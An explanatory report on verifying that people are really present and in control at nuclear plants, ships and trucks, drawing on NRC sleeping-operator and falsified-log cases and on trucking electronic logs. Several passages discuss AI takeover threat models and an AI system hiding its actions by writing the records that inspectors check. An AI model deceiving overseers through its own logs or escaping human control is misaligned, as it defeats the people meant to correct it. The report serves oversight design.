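# Inspecting and Verifying Human Staffing and Control at Critical Facilities

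## What an inspector of human staffing has to establish

Many laws require people to be present and in charge where a machine could do great harm, such as at the controls of a nuclear reactor, on the bridge of a ship, or at the wheel of a heavy truck. These laws are staffing rules, which require a given number of qualified people to fill given posts, such as reactor operator. An automation limit goes further and forbids machines to perform a given task or make a given decision without a human. Legislators have begun to propose such limits for artificial intelligence (AI). A California bill of 2026, SB 1011, would require human oversight wherever a utility uses AI in its electricity or gas network, according to E&E News' *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*. A more ambitious idea is that keeping people in critical physical work would protect humanity against AI systems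 that escape control.

These rules are worth little unless someone can check whether the people are actually present and in control. Inspectors of reactors, ships and trucks have long experience of trying to check this and of being fooled.

### One shift at Shearon Harris

On November 28, 1994, both reactor operators on shift at the Shearon Harris nuclear plant in North Carolina left the control room while the reactor was at power. For about four minutes, a senior operator and three trainees watched the plant. One trainee had the primary controls, another had the balance-of-plant controls, and the third had the senior operator's desk, so a visitor who only counted the people there would have seen nothing wrong.

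The control room was nevertheless staffed below the legal minimum. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described the episode in *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995). Its rules require a licensed senior operator in the control room whenever the unit is operating, and a second licensed person at the controls. The trainees had no licences, so they did not count towards this minimum. One of them realised that nobody was supervising him, and the senior operator paged a colleague to come back.

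Was the room staffed? Legally, no. But the people in it were apparently awake, one of them was fully qualified, and the notice records no harm. The answer depends on what the rule is supposed to secure, and the NRC's staff had long wanted more than a body in a chair. In *Guidance on Being Operator at the Controls of a Nuclear Power Plant* (1976) they wrote that the operator must attend to the plant's condition at all times, stay alert and be capable of acting before things become unsafe. The operator also needs a clear view of the panels and access to them, and may not cover two reactors at once. Four properties lie behind these demands:

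- Presence: the required person is physically at the post.
- Attention: the person present is awake and following what the equipment does.
- Competence: the person could take the right action if it were needed.
- Control: the action happens only if the person commands it, and the person can stop it.

Control is usually the property that matters, and it is the hardest to see. Any of the others can hold without it.

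In the familiar case, staff are present but not in control. The Independent's *Indonesia's Batik Air pilots fell asleep for almost 30 minutes mid-flight* reported, from the preliminary findings of Indonesia's transport safety committee, that the captain and co-pilot of a flight to Jakarta slept at the same time for about 28 minutes on January 25, 2024. The flight had more than 150 passengers aboard and made several navigational errors. Both seats were occupied and the paperwork was in order. The captain held an airline transport licence and had 6,304 flight hours, according to Viva's *KNKT Reveals Investigation of Pilot, Co-pilot Fall Asleep on Flight*. Reactor operators at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania also slept on duty in the 1980s.

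Staff can be attentive without being in control, as the remote workers who help driverless vehicles show. Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). The agents hold driving licences and undergo drug tests, but the company said in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) that they "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". Only a response team in the United States can move a stopped car. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, described a similar arrangement in a letter published by Senator Markey's office. Its system stays in control of the truck and acts on a specialist's suggestion only when it can find a safe way to do so. Although neither company hides this, an inspector who found attentive, licensed drivers at their screens could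 wrongly conclude that they were driving.

American nuclear law now allows a plant to have competent operators who do not fully control it. Some reactors can raise and lower their output to follow demand on the grid. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements*, a plant licensed under the new rules for advanced reactors may do this if an operator, an automated control system or an automatic protection system can refuse an unsafe demand. A companion section, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, requires that the design let the operator shut the reactor down at once. But the power level can still change without any command from a person, so even an excellent operator may be able to stop the reactor without controlling every change in its output.

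A licence on file is not enough to establish that an operator is competent. Under the licence conditions in the Code of Federal Regulations, an operator who has not been actively doing the job may not simply resume it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) makes a similar point about AI oversight, calling human control fictional when the reviewer lacks time, evidence or authority.

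### Declarations, evidence and two kinds of error

An inspector normally starts from a declaration, which is the inspected party's own statement of what happened. It may be a worker's shift log, a company's crew list or a state's treaty report. Evidence is anything that makes the declaration more or less likely to be true. The most useful evidence is an independent record, meaning a record of the same event from a source that the declaration's author does not control.

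The driverless-car companies, for example, each declared that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. Senator Markey's office believes a federal investigation of an accident involving a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on that claim. The remote staff may have had more influence than the company declared, which is the opposite of the error an inspector might expect.

An inspector can miss a real violation or raise a false alarm against a party that complied. A stricter check usually misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms. The NRC's notice, which illustrates this problem, lists seven lapses between 1992 and 1994, all apparently honest. The shortest lasted 5 to 10 seconds, at H. B. Robinson, and the longest about 22 minutes, at Byron. At Hope Creek, two supervisors left by different exits, each believing that the other was staying. An alarm set to ring after a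 minute's absence would have missed at least three of the seven lapses. Set to five minutes, it would have caught the one at Byron and perhaps one other. Set to ring immediately, it would also have gone off whenever an operator stepped away from the panels in an emergency to check an alarm, which the 1976 guidance allows.

When violations are rare, even a check with a low false-alarm rate can produce more false accusations than correct ones. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 shifts, 5 are short of staff. A check that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 995 will produce about 4.5 correct findings and 20 false ones, so around four accusations in five will be wrong. If the inspector accuses only when a second, equally accurate check agrees, the correct findings fall to about 4 and the false ones to 0.4. This improvement depends on the two checks making their mistakes independently,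 so the second check adds nothing if both rely on the same faulty clock.

The notice explains how five of those seven lapses were discovered. Each time, someone on shift noticed the problem, either a colleague, a trainee or the offender himself, and none of these people was trying to hide anything.

### Who is cheating

A worker might deceive the employer by signing a sheet to say that he walked round the plant at three in the morning when he stayed in his chair. The doors on the route log every badge, so an inspector can check the sheet against the log. The worker cannot alter the log, and the employer has good reason to help because it paid for a round that it did not get.

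The same check can fail completely when the company itself is cheating. Suppose it has cut the night shift from three people to one, and the remaining worker carries three badges. The sheet and the log now agree, but both are false. The log is no longer an independent record, because the company that made the declaration also controls it. The inspector needs evidence the company does not control, from an unannounced visit, a supplier's invoices or an employee willing to talk. Employees are the company's main weakness, because every worker who helps with the fraud can also expose it.

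A state that shields its companies can block access to much of this evidence. It employs the national inspectors, holds the tax and immigration records, and can punish employees who talk. It may want to shield them if automating gives its ports or power stations an advantage over foreign rivals that keep to an agreed limit. For a foreign government, a clean report from the national inspectorate is then only another declaration, so it needs evidence that the host state cannot alter.

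Finally, an automated system may produce the records. It might be simple software that fills in a missing entry with the expected value, or an AI system that conceals what it is doing. In either case the managers may be deceived too, and there may be no accomplice who could confess. If the system writes both the shift sheet and the door log, their agreement is not independent evidence that either is true. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, recommend comparing what an AI system reports to its operators with what its actions reveal. At a power station, that would mean checking the log against valve positions or fuel use, measured by instruments the system cannot write to. Their method is exploratory and has not been tested on a confirmed loss-of-control incident. They also drew on interviews with 14 experts and found that as AI agents prove useful, operators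 review their work less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. An entirely accurate log, including its record of the operator's approval, can then still be poor evidence of human control.

### The case for keeping people in critical physical work

The simplest form of the argument, from the research group AI Impacts, is that AI systems need electricity from a grid and people run the grid's power plants, so a system that killed everybody would soon lose its power supply. This protection ends once there is what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems with the chips, robots and power plants they need to keep making copies of themselves if every human died. She observes that AI systems might be clever enough to become self-sufficient but still unable to do so quickly if people had kept the physical work of building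 and maintaining power plants. An automation limit would deliberately preserve that dependence. If power plants, ports and factories cannot run without people, an AI system cannot act on a large scale without human cooperation, which people can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a slower, institutional version of the case, arguing that economies and states have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation.

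The argument has at least four premises. First, AI's dependence on human workers has to be real and lasting. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. Second, the people at the posts must have control. Cotra and Lee both accept that an AI system could one day direct workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly as they are told. Such workers would supply only the actuation, the physical step that carries out the AI's commands. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* treats AI-directed human labour as the first stage of rapid industrial growth, ahead of robot factories. Third, enough of the workers have to refuse when it matters. An AI system might deceive or coerce them, and Cotra thinks it plausible that AI could take over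 while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Fourth, the dependence must hold nearly everywhere, since one country with automated mines, power plants and chip factories might be enough for AI to manage without human workers. An inspector can help check the first, second and fourth premises, but no inspection can establish whether people would refuse.

### Why pretending pays

Cotra expects AI companies and chip factories to race to automate their own work as soon as they can, because it will be faster and cheaper. An employer that obeys an automation limit has to pay a full crew and work at the crew's pace, while one that openly defies the limit risks its licence. An employer that pretends to comply avoids both problems, because machines do the work and it pays only for enough people to look compliant. This advantage grows as more rivals obey the limit, but a company that suspects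 its rivals of cheating also has a reason to cheat.

The problem arises for any rule that reserves work for humans, whatever its purpose. Bill Gates has proposed "Human Reserved" jobs, mainly out of concern for employment. He thinks an extreme version might initially cover 40% of jobs. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) asked what would stop companies from cheating, and what a country would do if foreign competitors automated the same work.

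A company can more easily pretend that a post is staffed when the operator isn't needed. If a valve opens only when somebody turns it by hand, every opening is evidence that somebody was there, and a company that sends the worker home loses production. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for decisions, in which the system cannot proceed without a human gatekeeper's approval. If the operator is redundant, the machine runs the same way whether or not anyone is there, so the inspector has to rely on logs, badges and cameras, all of which the company may control.

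Redundant operators will soon become more common at reactors if developers adopt the NRC's new licensing framework, which Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported in March. The framework creates a class of plant that must meet its safety criteria without relying on human action in an accident, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets out. The owner must still provide enough licensed operators to monitor the reactor continually. This is sensible engineering, and the NRC has noted that fixed crew sizes based on large older reactors could require too many operators or too few. But if the post were empty for a night, the reactor would probably run as usual, and even an accident might not reveal that nobody was there. A shutdown test ordered by the inspector would show only that the button worked and that someone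 was present to press it on the day of the test.

This kind of operator also gives little support to the argument about AI. If the operator walked out in protest without first shutting it down, the reactor could keep supplying the data centre.

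## Resident inspectors in nuclear control rooms

The NRC checks compliance with its staffing rule by stationing its own inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. Much of the rule sets minimum numbers of licensed operators. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a plant with one reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on site for each shift while the reactor is running. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where two reactors share a control room, the minimum is two senior operators and three operators whenever either reactor is running. The requirement for a second licensed person at the controls, which Shearon Harris violated, applies separately to each reactor that has fuel in it. Nobody may adjust other equipment that could change a reactor's power without the knowledge and consent of the operator at the controls.

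An inspector can check staffing numbers with a shift roster, a list of licences and a look round the control room, but it is much harder to find out what the crew does when no inspector is there.

### The resident inspectors

NRC inspectors used to travel to the plants from five regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to LegiStorm's *Is It Working* (1979), a summary of a congressional audit report. The NRC's predecessor began a trial of resident inspectors in 1974, and the commissioners adopted the idea in 1977. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 sped up the programme's growth. By 1981 every operating plant had resident inspectors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

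Each plant now has at least two resident inspectors. The regulation, as published on FindLaw, requires the company to give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of a regular employee, once they have identified themselves and met the site's access rules. Residents visit the control room, watch the operators work and read their logbooks. NRC's *Plant Status* (2026), the instructions in force since July, tells them to review the logs several times a week and compare them with what the control panels show. They also check any waivers of the limits on working hours and look for signs of fatigue, which they should report to the plant's managers immediately.

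The instructions let residents decide how often to tour the plant, based on risk. Two residents who each work 40 hours a week can be on site for at most 80 of the week's 168 hours, so they can only sample nights and weekends.

An inspector who spends years at one plant may also grow too close to the people there. The NRC first planned to have one resident per site, and in an early programme document it discussed the danger that this person would lose objectivity. It proposed choosing mature inspectors and limiting their tours, but considered a second inspector at the same site the best protection. Residents may now stay at a plant for no more than seven years, and the agency discourages them from socialising with plant employees (NRC, 2022). Rotation means that each new resident has to learn the plant. An NRC staff paper (1997) reported that residents were less experienced on average than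 in the past and that more had left the programme in each of the previous four years.

### Peach Bottom, 1987

On March 24, 1987, the NRC's regional office received a tip that operators at Peach Bottom had been sleeping in the control room. The next day it began sending inspectors to watch the room almost continuously. On March 31 it ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric Company, to shut down the only running reactor within 36 hours. The other was already down for refuelling.

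The NRC published the initial findings in *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). For at least five months, control-room staff, including operators, senior operators and shift supervisors, had periodically slept or otherwise neglected their duties, particularly on the 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift. The NRC concluded that the supervisors and the managers above them either knew about this and condoned it, or should have known and stopped it.

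*Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* (Gutierrez, 1987) records that a company lawyer telephoned the NRC in May, having heard third-hand that an operator had twice had to wake a sleeping NRC inspector. NRC investigators traced the story to the night of March 29 and interviewed the operator. He said that the inspector's eyes had closed and his head had dropped, and that he had talked to the inspector to keep him awake, but he could not say whether the inspector had slept. The inspector admitted that his eyes had drooped but denied sleeping. He said he had left the room to revive himself, as his instructions required. The investigators found the allegation unsubstantiated, although they accepted that the inspector had been in danger of falling asleep.

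They also had the company's door log, which recorded when each inspector entered and left the control room. According to the log, at least one inspector was there all night, except for 27 minutes when both were at lunch. The second inspector was also out of the room for 23 minutes from 3:35 a.m. and for another 23 from 4:59. A shift supervisor remembered seeing the tired inspector with his chin on his chest between 3:30 and 4:00, so for part of that night, the only person watching the operators for the NRC may have been struggling to stay awake. The company controlled the log and had some interest in embarrassing the NRC, but most entries supported the inspectors' account, so there is little reason to suspect tampering.

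In August 1988 the NRC proposed to fine the company $1.25 million, the largest fine in the agency's history. It also announced fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 present or former operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The agency had never fined individual operators before. The shutdown may well have cost the company more than the fine, because both reactors were still waiting for permission to restart in December 1988, almost 21 months after the order. During the shutdown, the company replaced the plant's entire chain of operations managers. In 2007 a security guard at the site filmed colleagues asleep on duty.

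### Why the residents had not stopped it

The NRC already knew that Peach Bottom was badly run. Thomas Murley, who headed its reactor office, listed the warnings for Maryland's congressional delegation in February 1988, in testimony filed with Gutierrez's memo. The agency had fined the company three times in 1983 and 1984 over staff errors. In June 1986 it fined the company another $200,000 for errors by four licensed operators, which it took as evidence of general complacency. It had also strengthened its inspections, and by the time Murley testified, Peach Bottom had three resident inspectors, one more than most two-reactor sites.

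Before 1987, however, NRC inspectors had caught only one operator who seemed to be asleep there, and the discovery was largely luck. Johnson and Florek (1985) wrote in *Report No. 50-278/85-22* that an inspector from the regional office was in the control room at about 6:15 a.m. on June 10, 1985, for a leak test on Unit 2. He noticed the Unit 3 operator sitting beside the controls with his eyes closed and his head tilted back, while the reactor ran at 78% power. The inspector crossed the room for a better look and told the shift supervisor. The operator sat up when the supervisor walked over and said his name in a normal voice.

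The inspector at first thought the supervisor had touched the operator to wake him, but later he was not sure. The supervisor did not believe the operator had been asleep. The company investigated and concluded that the operator had been awake and had closed his eyes to make the inspector think he was sleeping. It disciplined him, and the NRC described him in its report as "apparently inattentive". Although the inspector had seen the operator directly, he could not prove that the operator was asleep.

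Timing probably explains much of the residents' failure, since the sleeping was worst in the hours when they were least likely to be there. According to an NRC list of management failures filed with the same testimony, shift superintendents and supervisors had taken part themselves, and plant managers had told neither their superiors nor the NRC. The company's quality-assurance staff, who were supposed to provide an independent check, had been discouraged from finding fault with management. Even a surprise visit may fail against a crew like this, because one person who is awake can rouse the others when the inspector enters.

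The list also mentioned inadequate staffing and excessive overtime. A resident inspector could have found evidence of both during the day by checking rosters and time sheets, without seeing anyone asleep.

### Fewer inspection hours

On March 25, 2026, the NRC's commissioners approved a large cut in baseline inspections, which every plant receives regardless of its record. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) had proposed a 38% cut, from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year per site. The figure for the existing programme is an estimate based on a site with two reactors.

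| Area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Performance data, problem-solving and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The security figures come from a separate proposal that also covers mock attacks on plants. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) sets out the commissioners' own changes. The commissioners cut a 175-hour engineering inspection from once a year to once every three years, which saves about another 117 hours a year. They also kept a team inspection of how plants correct their own problems, which King wanted to fold into the residents' work, so some hours will be added back.

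The cut directly affects control rooms, where inspectors used to have to set aside time each quarter to observe the operators. King recommended dropping this requirement because residents see the operators anyway during other inspections. That is partly reasonable, but an inspector checking a pump test may not notice whether the crew is alert, and may not come in the middle of the night.

The NRC's main justification is that the plants have become safer. King reported that events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60% in 25 years, and that sudden reactor shutdowns had fallen to roughly half their early-2000s rate. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 and a 2025 presidential order also pushed the agency to reduce the burden on industry. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) that the changes "right-size our oversight program". NEI,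 the industry's trade association, welcomed them in *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, arguing that inspectors could now concentrate on the most significant issues. It pointed out that plants would keep their two residents and that poorly performing plants would get extra inspections.

Some of the criticism came from inside the agency. King's paper conceded that inspectors might miss hidden problems without large team inspections and might be slower to spot early signs of declining safety. The NRC's Midwestern regional office formally declined to concur with the paper because it objected to a separate change to the threshold for documenting a finding. The NRC has kept the text of that objection confidential. Under the new threshold, a problem generally has to have had some actual impact before inspectors record it as a finding. If an operator slept while the reactor ran smoothly, the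 incident might not qualify, although the NRC can still take stronger action over a wilful violation.

The safety record is good evidence that the equipment has become more reliable, but much weaker evidence that operators are awake, because a reactor can run normally for months with nobody paying attention, as Peach Bottom apparently did. King acknowledged that counts of inspection findings are also flawed, since they reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again as inspections recovered. King therefore relied mainly on near misses, shutdowns and the more serious findings.

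### What an inspector in the room can establish

A year has 8,760 hours, so 1,245 hours of inspection would cover about 14% of it, down from 23% before the cut. Even 14% greatly overstates how much of the time anyone is watching the operators. Inspectors often work in teams, so one hour by the clock can count as several hours of inspection. They also inspect the rest of the plant, including fire and radiation protection. The 14% does leave out the residents' routine control-room walkdowns, though, because the NRC treats these as separate from direct inspection.

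Continuous observation would take far more inspector time. During the 1987 watch, the NRC assigned two inspectors to each evening and night shift so that one could relieve the other. With one inspector on the day shift, that arrangement would take 40 hours of work a day, or 14,600 a year, which is nearly twelve times the new allowance for the whole site.

Spot checks can still catch habitual lapses. Suppose an operator sleeps for one hour of every eight-hour night shift, and an inspector visits at a random moment during one of those shifts each month. The inspector has a one-in-eight chance of finding him asleep on each visit and a 49% chance of finding him asleep at least once in five visits, assuming nobody wakes him first. An inspector would almost certainly miss a brief, isolated lapse like those the NRC described in 1995. Some plants responded to those lapses by fitting clips or bands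 to operators' security cards to remind them not to leave the room.

An inspector in the control room can check who is present and whether they are licensed. Attention is harder to judge, because whether a person's eyes are open does not reliably show whether they are awake or following the instruments. A quiet shift also reveals little about whether the crew could handle an emergency. When not in the control room, the inspector depends on the plant's records. The door log from March 1987 recorded the inspectors' movements to the minute, but it could not show whether one of them had slept.

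## False watch and patrol records at nuclear plants

Much of the watching at a nuclear plant happens outside the control room, where a resident inspector is even less likely to see it. On each shift, auxiliary operators, most of whom hold no NRC licence, walk set routes called rounds to read gauges and check for leaks, strange noises and overheating equipment. A fire watch is a simpler job. When a smoke detector, sprinkler or fire barrier is out of service, the plant must send someone to the room, often once an hour, to look for fire or anything that might start one.

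In both jobs, the main evidence that somebody did the work is a log entry by that same person. This is weak evidence, because a worker who skips the walk can sign anyway to avoid having to explain a blank line. Conditions at the plant are unlikely to reveal the false entry. Many gauges on a steadily running reactor barely move from one shift to the next, so he can copy the last set of readings, and a missed fire watch has no visible effect unless there is a fire.

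A false entry can be illegal even if the equipment was fine. Section 50.9 of the NRC's regulations requires a company's mandatory records to be complete and accurate in all material respects. Section 50.5 lets the agency act directly against anyone, including workers without a licence, who deliberately breaks such a rule or gives the company false information.

### The door-card comparison at Seabrook

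On March 1, 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire compared an auxiliary operator's log with the security department's computer records, which showed each time someone used a key card to enter certain parts of the plant. The operator had marked areas "SAT", for satisfactory, to show that he had inspected them, but the computer had no record of him entering some of those areas. The NRC's *Falsification of Plant Records* (1992), also known as Information Notice 92-30, describes the check, which was part of a company programme to make sure that operators did their assigned work.

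The operator could not edit the security department's records. He could have lent his card to a colleague, but the colleague would have had to walk the route, which would have taken about as much effort as doing the round.

Seabrook's owner set up a review team, which interviewed the people involved and their managers, searched records going back to the plant's full-power licence, and found more discrepancies. Some broke the plant's technical specifications, the binding operating limits in its licence, and some involved licensed operators. Other companies also compared door records with logged rounds. Random checks at Haddam Neck in Connecticut had found nothing by late April, but at Millstone, in the same state, several equipment operators had logged rounds they had not completed. Oyster Creek in New Jersey was already making random comparisons and caught several operators that way. At the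 three plants with false logs, at least one person lost his job, several resigned and several others were suspended.

### What the NRC found across the industry

NRC inspectors then examined how well each company could get accurate readings from its operators. The NRC's *Verification of Plant Records* (1993), issued as Generic Letter 93-03, reported that about 30 sites had at least one discrepancy between door records and logs.

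That figure is hard to interpret. A single mismatch was enough to count, and companies that checked more entries were more likely to find one. Skipped rounds could also escape notice more easily at plants where fewer areas had computerised access. But the problem clearly went beyond a few auxiliary operators, because several companies also caught contract fire watches and radiation-protection technicians.

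Some of the mismatches may have been false alarms. Several companies found that operators were unsure what their signature on a log sheet meant, and some thought it certified only that somebody had done the round. If one operator walked the route and another signed, the signer's card would show no entries even though the round had been done. An inspector therefore has to check the cards of everyone on the shift before accusing the signer of recording a round that nobody did.

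At one plant, the logs should have looked suspicious even without door records. Managers reviewed the schedule and concluded that operators could not reasonably complete the specified rounds in the time allowed, partly because they had to put on protective clothing each time they entered a radiation area and take it off when they left. A log that showed every round properly finished on time was therefore probably false. An inspector can check any post's schedule the same way, by adding up the time needed for walking, dressing and reading gauges. If the work does not fit into the shift, the company deserves at least as much blame as the worker, because it has left him to either admit failure every day or sign for work he did not do.

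The NRC sent a notice of violation to every company with falsified logs but fined none of them. It reasoned that the companies had found the violations themselves, on their own initiative or in checks prompted by the 1992 notice, and had corrected the weaknesses and disciplined the staff. It also left the discipline of individuals to their employers, whose penalties for licensed operators ranged from unpaid leave to dismissal. However, it warned that it might punish individuals directly in future.

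### Cases since 2011

The practice continued after the warning. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees*, a public register of its more serious cases, lists several later ones. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2016 covers missed fire watches at Browns Ferry. Insurance Journal reported that workers at Robinson had skipped hourly checks of two emergency generator rooms and logged them as done. The largest known group was at Vogtle, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Proposes $145,000 Penalty for Southern Nuclear Operating Co*.

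| Plant | Work missed | People | Period | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farley, Alabama | Hourly fire watches | 4 contract workers | September to December 2011 | Notice of violation, no fine (2013) |
| Pilgrim, Massachusetts | Hourly fire watches | Number not given | June 2012 to June 2014 | Notice of violation, no fine (2016) |
| Waterford, Louisiana | Hourly fire watches | 7, plus a supervisor and a manager | Not given | Settlement, no fine (2016) |
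| Browns Ferry, Alabama | Fire watches | Number not given | Not given | Proposed fine of $140,000 (2016) |
| Vogtle, Georgia | Operator rounds | At least 13 operators | August to October 2016 | Proposed fine of $145,000 |
| Robinson, South Carolina | Hourly fire watches | Number not given | 2017 | Retraining at the owner's six nuclear plants |
| Waterford, Louisiana | Parts of operator rounds | Number not given | Not given | Notice of violation, no fine (2019) |

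How the violations were discovered probably explains part of the difference in penalties. At Vogtle, an NRC inspection identified them. A later investigation concluded that at least 13 operators had not completed their rounds but had entered data in an electronic log to show that they had. In the 2019 Waterford case, operators had repeatedly failed to tour all their areas, but the NRC did not fine the company and gave it credit for identifying and correcting the problem. The register does not record who first noticed the false entries at Farley or Pilgrim.

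This leniency gives companies a reason to audit their own logs, at least if they expect the NRC to find the problem otherwise. A company that thinks the NRC is unlikely to find it may be better off not looking. In 2025, 79% of the NRC's escalated enforcement actions, its more serious category, were notices without a fine, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). The NRC sees this as a good sign because it suggests that most companies find and correct their own violations. It could also mean that the agency mainly learns of violations that companies choose to look for.

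Waterford's fire-watch case shows how an internal check can fail even after someone reports suspected wrongdoing. A supervisor received such information about the fire watches and deliberately did nothing. A manager also gave incomplete and inaccurate information to an official reviewing whether one of the contract workers could be trusted with access to the plant. The company promised better oversight of contractors, and in return the NRC issued neither a fine nor a notice of violation.

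The false entries at Pilgrim should have been easy to find. According to the NRC, they occurred on multiple occasions over about two years. An hourly watch on a single room would produce about 18,000 entries in that time. If one entry in 20 was false, comparing 50 random entries with door records would have had a 92% chance of exposing at least one. It seems that, two decades after Seabrook, nobody was regularly making this comparison, unless the false entries were much rarer or the rooms had no card readers.

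### The newest cases

The closest recent parallel is a case at the Hatch plant in Georgia. In August 2024 the NRC cited a senior radiation-protection technician there who had repeatedly submitted survey results for areas he had not entered, copying the numbers from earlier surveys.

None of the seven cases in the NRC's *2025 Reactor Actions* (2025) concerned false records of rounds or fire watches. The NRC's *2026 Individual Actions* (2026) had named two people by mid-February, both for breaching the conditions of their licences, but gave no details. These lists are poor evidence that falsification has stopped, because the NRC normally records less serious violations only in its inspection reports.

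The NRC still receives allegations of this kind. Its *Office of Investigations Annual Report* for fiscal year 2025 counted 11 new investigations of suspected false statements, up from seven the year before, although the annual number has ranged from six to 13 since 2021 without a clear trend. In one case closed in fiscal year 2025, investigators found that a senior reactor operator had deliberately put inaccurate documents into his plant's system for tracking and correcting problems.

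Another investigation concerned trainee reactor operators accused of signing off watches they had not completed. The investigators did not find enough evidence of deliberate falsification but found "widespread misunderstanding" of the rules. The NRC had reported similar confusion about signatures in 1993.

### How many records must agree

The Seabrook comparison suggests testing any record of human work by asking how many separate records would have to agree for a lie to go undetected, and who controls each one. Seabrook had two records, each controlled by a different party, so the operator could not falsify both without help.

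A second signature adds less than it seems to if the signer does not check the work. At FitzPatrick in New York, technicians were supposed to independently verify the positions of certain valves after someone had moved them. They failed to do these checks or to document them accurately, according to the 2012 settlement in the NRC's register. Having a colleague present can make more difference. Associated Press' *Nuke commission says radiation worker falsified records* (2017) reported on a technician at the closed Vermont Yankee plant who failed to test night-shift workers for radiation exposure and falsified the records for eight months. The workers were tested when a second technician was on duty.

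The result of the test also depends on who is cheating. If a shift supervisor joins in, the security department's records still provide a separate check. If the company itself wants the false record, an outside inspector effectively has only one source, because the company controls both the log and the door system. The NRC could partly restore the second source by receiving a copy of the door data as the computer creates it, so that the company could not edit the record after learning of an inspection. The company could still send one worker round with several cards.

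Replacing a paper log with an electronic one does not add an independent record. Operators at Vogtle typed their false entries into an electronic log, which depended on their honesty as much as a paper one would have. Electronic logs of truck drivers' hours are harder to falsify because the device also takes data from the engine.

### What door data cannot prove

A door record shows that a card opened a door at a certain time, but not who carried the card or whether that person looked at anything inside. The 1993 letter reported that some operators who had to make two tours in a shift did the first rigorously and the second much less formally. Both tours could have left identical door records.

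People can also invent readings while standing beside the equipment. In January 1992, two technicians at Vogtle did not follow the procedure for testing part of the system that automatically shuts down the reactor, then made up the data for the calibration sheet. They may well have been at the equipment, in which case a door record would have supported their story.

Workers who know about the comparison can defeat it by opening every door, glancing inside and moving on. If the doors also record exits, an inspector can look for visits too short for the work. If the plant's computer stores the same measurement that a gauge shows, the inspector can compare the stored values with the readings in the log. In areas with no such instruments, the inspector could leave a harmless numbered tag beside a piece of equipment and see whether the worker on the next round reports it.

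The NRC's *2025 Individual Actions* (2025) records that the agency cited a reactor operator at Arkansas Nuclear One for deliberate misconduct in March 2025. He had visited non-work websites hundreds of times while on watch. Door data would not have revealed this, because he was in the control room. The evidence probably came from the computer's browsing history.

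## Electronic records of truck drivers' hours

Until late 2017, many American truck drivers recorded their working hours on paper and could invent entries as easily as the nuclear workers who signed for rounds they had not made. Congress tried to stop this by requiring a log that takes some of its data from the truck's engine.

The log exists to enforce limits meant to prevent fatigue. A driver may drive for at most 11 hours, all within 14 hours of starting work, and then needs 10 hours off. He also may not drive after 60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 in eight. Federal rules of this kind date from 1937, and Levinson, in *‘Data Driven’ Review*, observes that truckers, their employers and their customers have been evading them ever since. One reason is pay. Nearly all drivers are paid only for the miles they drive, according to the trade news site FreightWaves, so a driver who waits four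 hours at a warehouse loses both income and part of the 14 hours.

A driver using paper logs could record rest he had never taken, or keep a second logbook to show inspectors. People in the industry called the logs "comic books". An inspector could compare a log with fuel receipts or toll records, but this took time at the roadside and revealed a false entry only if a receipt or toll record contradicted it.

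### How the device works

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates trucking companies, known as carriers. Its *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015) set out what an electronic logging device (ELD) has to do. Enforcement began in December 2017, with an exemption for trucks from before model year 2000.

The electronic logging device reads the truck's engine computer and gets the truck's position from satellites. The driver logs in at the start of a shift. Once the truck reaches 5 mph, the device records driving time automatically. When the driver stops, he chooses whether to record himself as on duty, off duty or resting in the sleeper berth. If the truck stands still for five minutes and he doesn't respond to a prompt, the device records him as on duty.

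Drivers and carriers can correct the log, but they must explain each change, and the device must keep the original entry. A carrier's correction needs the driver's approval. Nobody may change automatically recorded driving time to rest, but two drivers who share a truck may reassign driving time between them if the device credited the wrong person.

At a roadside inspection, the driver sends the log to the inspector electronically or shows it on a screen or printout. Under FMCSA's technical specification, the log file includes engine hours, miles, latitude and longitude, and a code for the origin of each entry. It also contains check values, calculated from the data so that a later alteration will produce a mismatch. These offer little protection against whoever writes the software, who can alter an entry and calculate a new check value to match.

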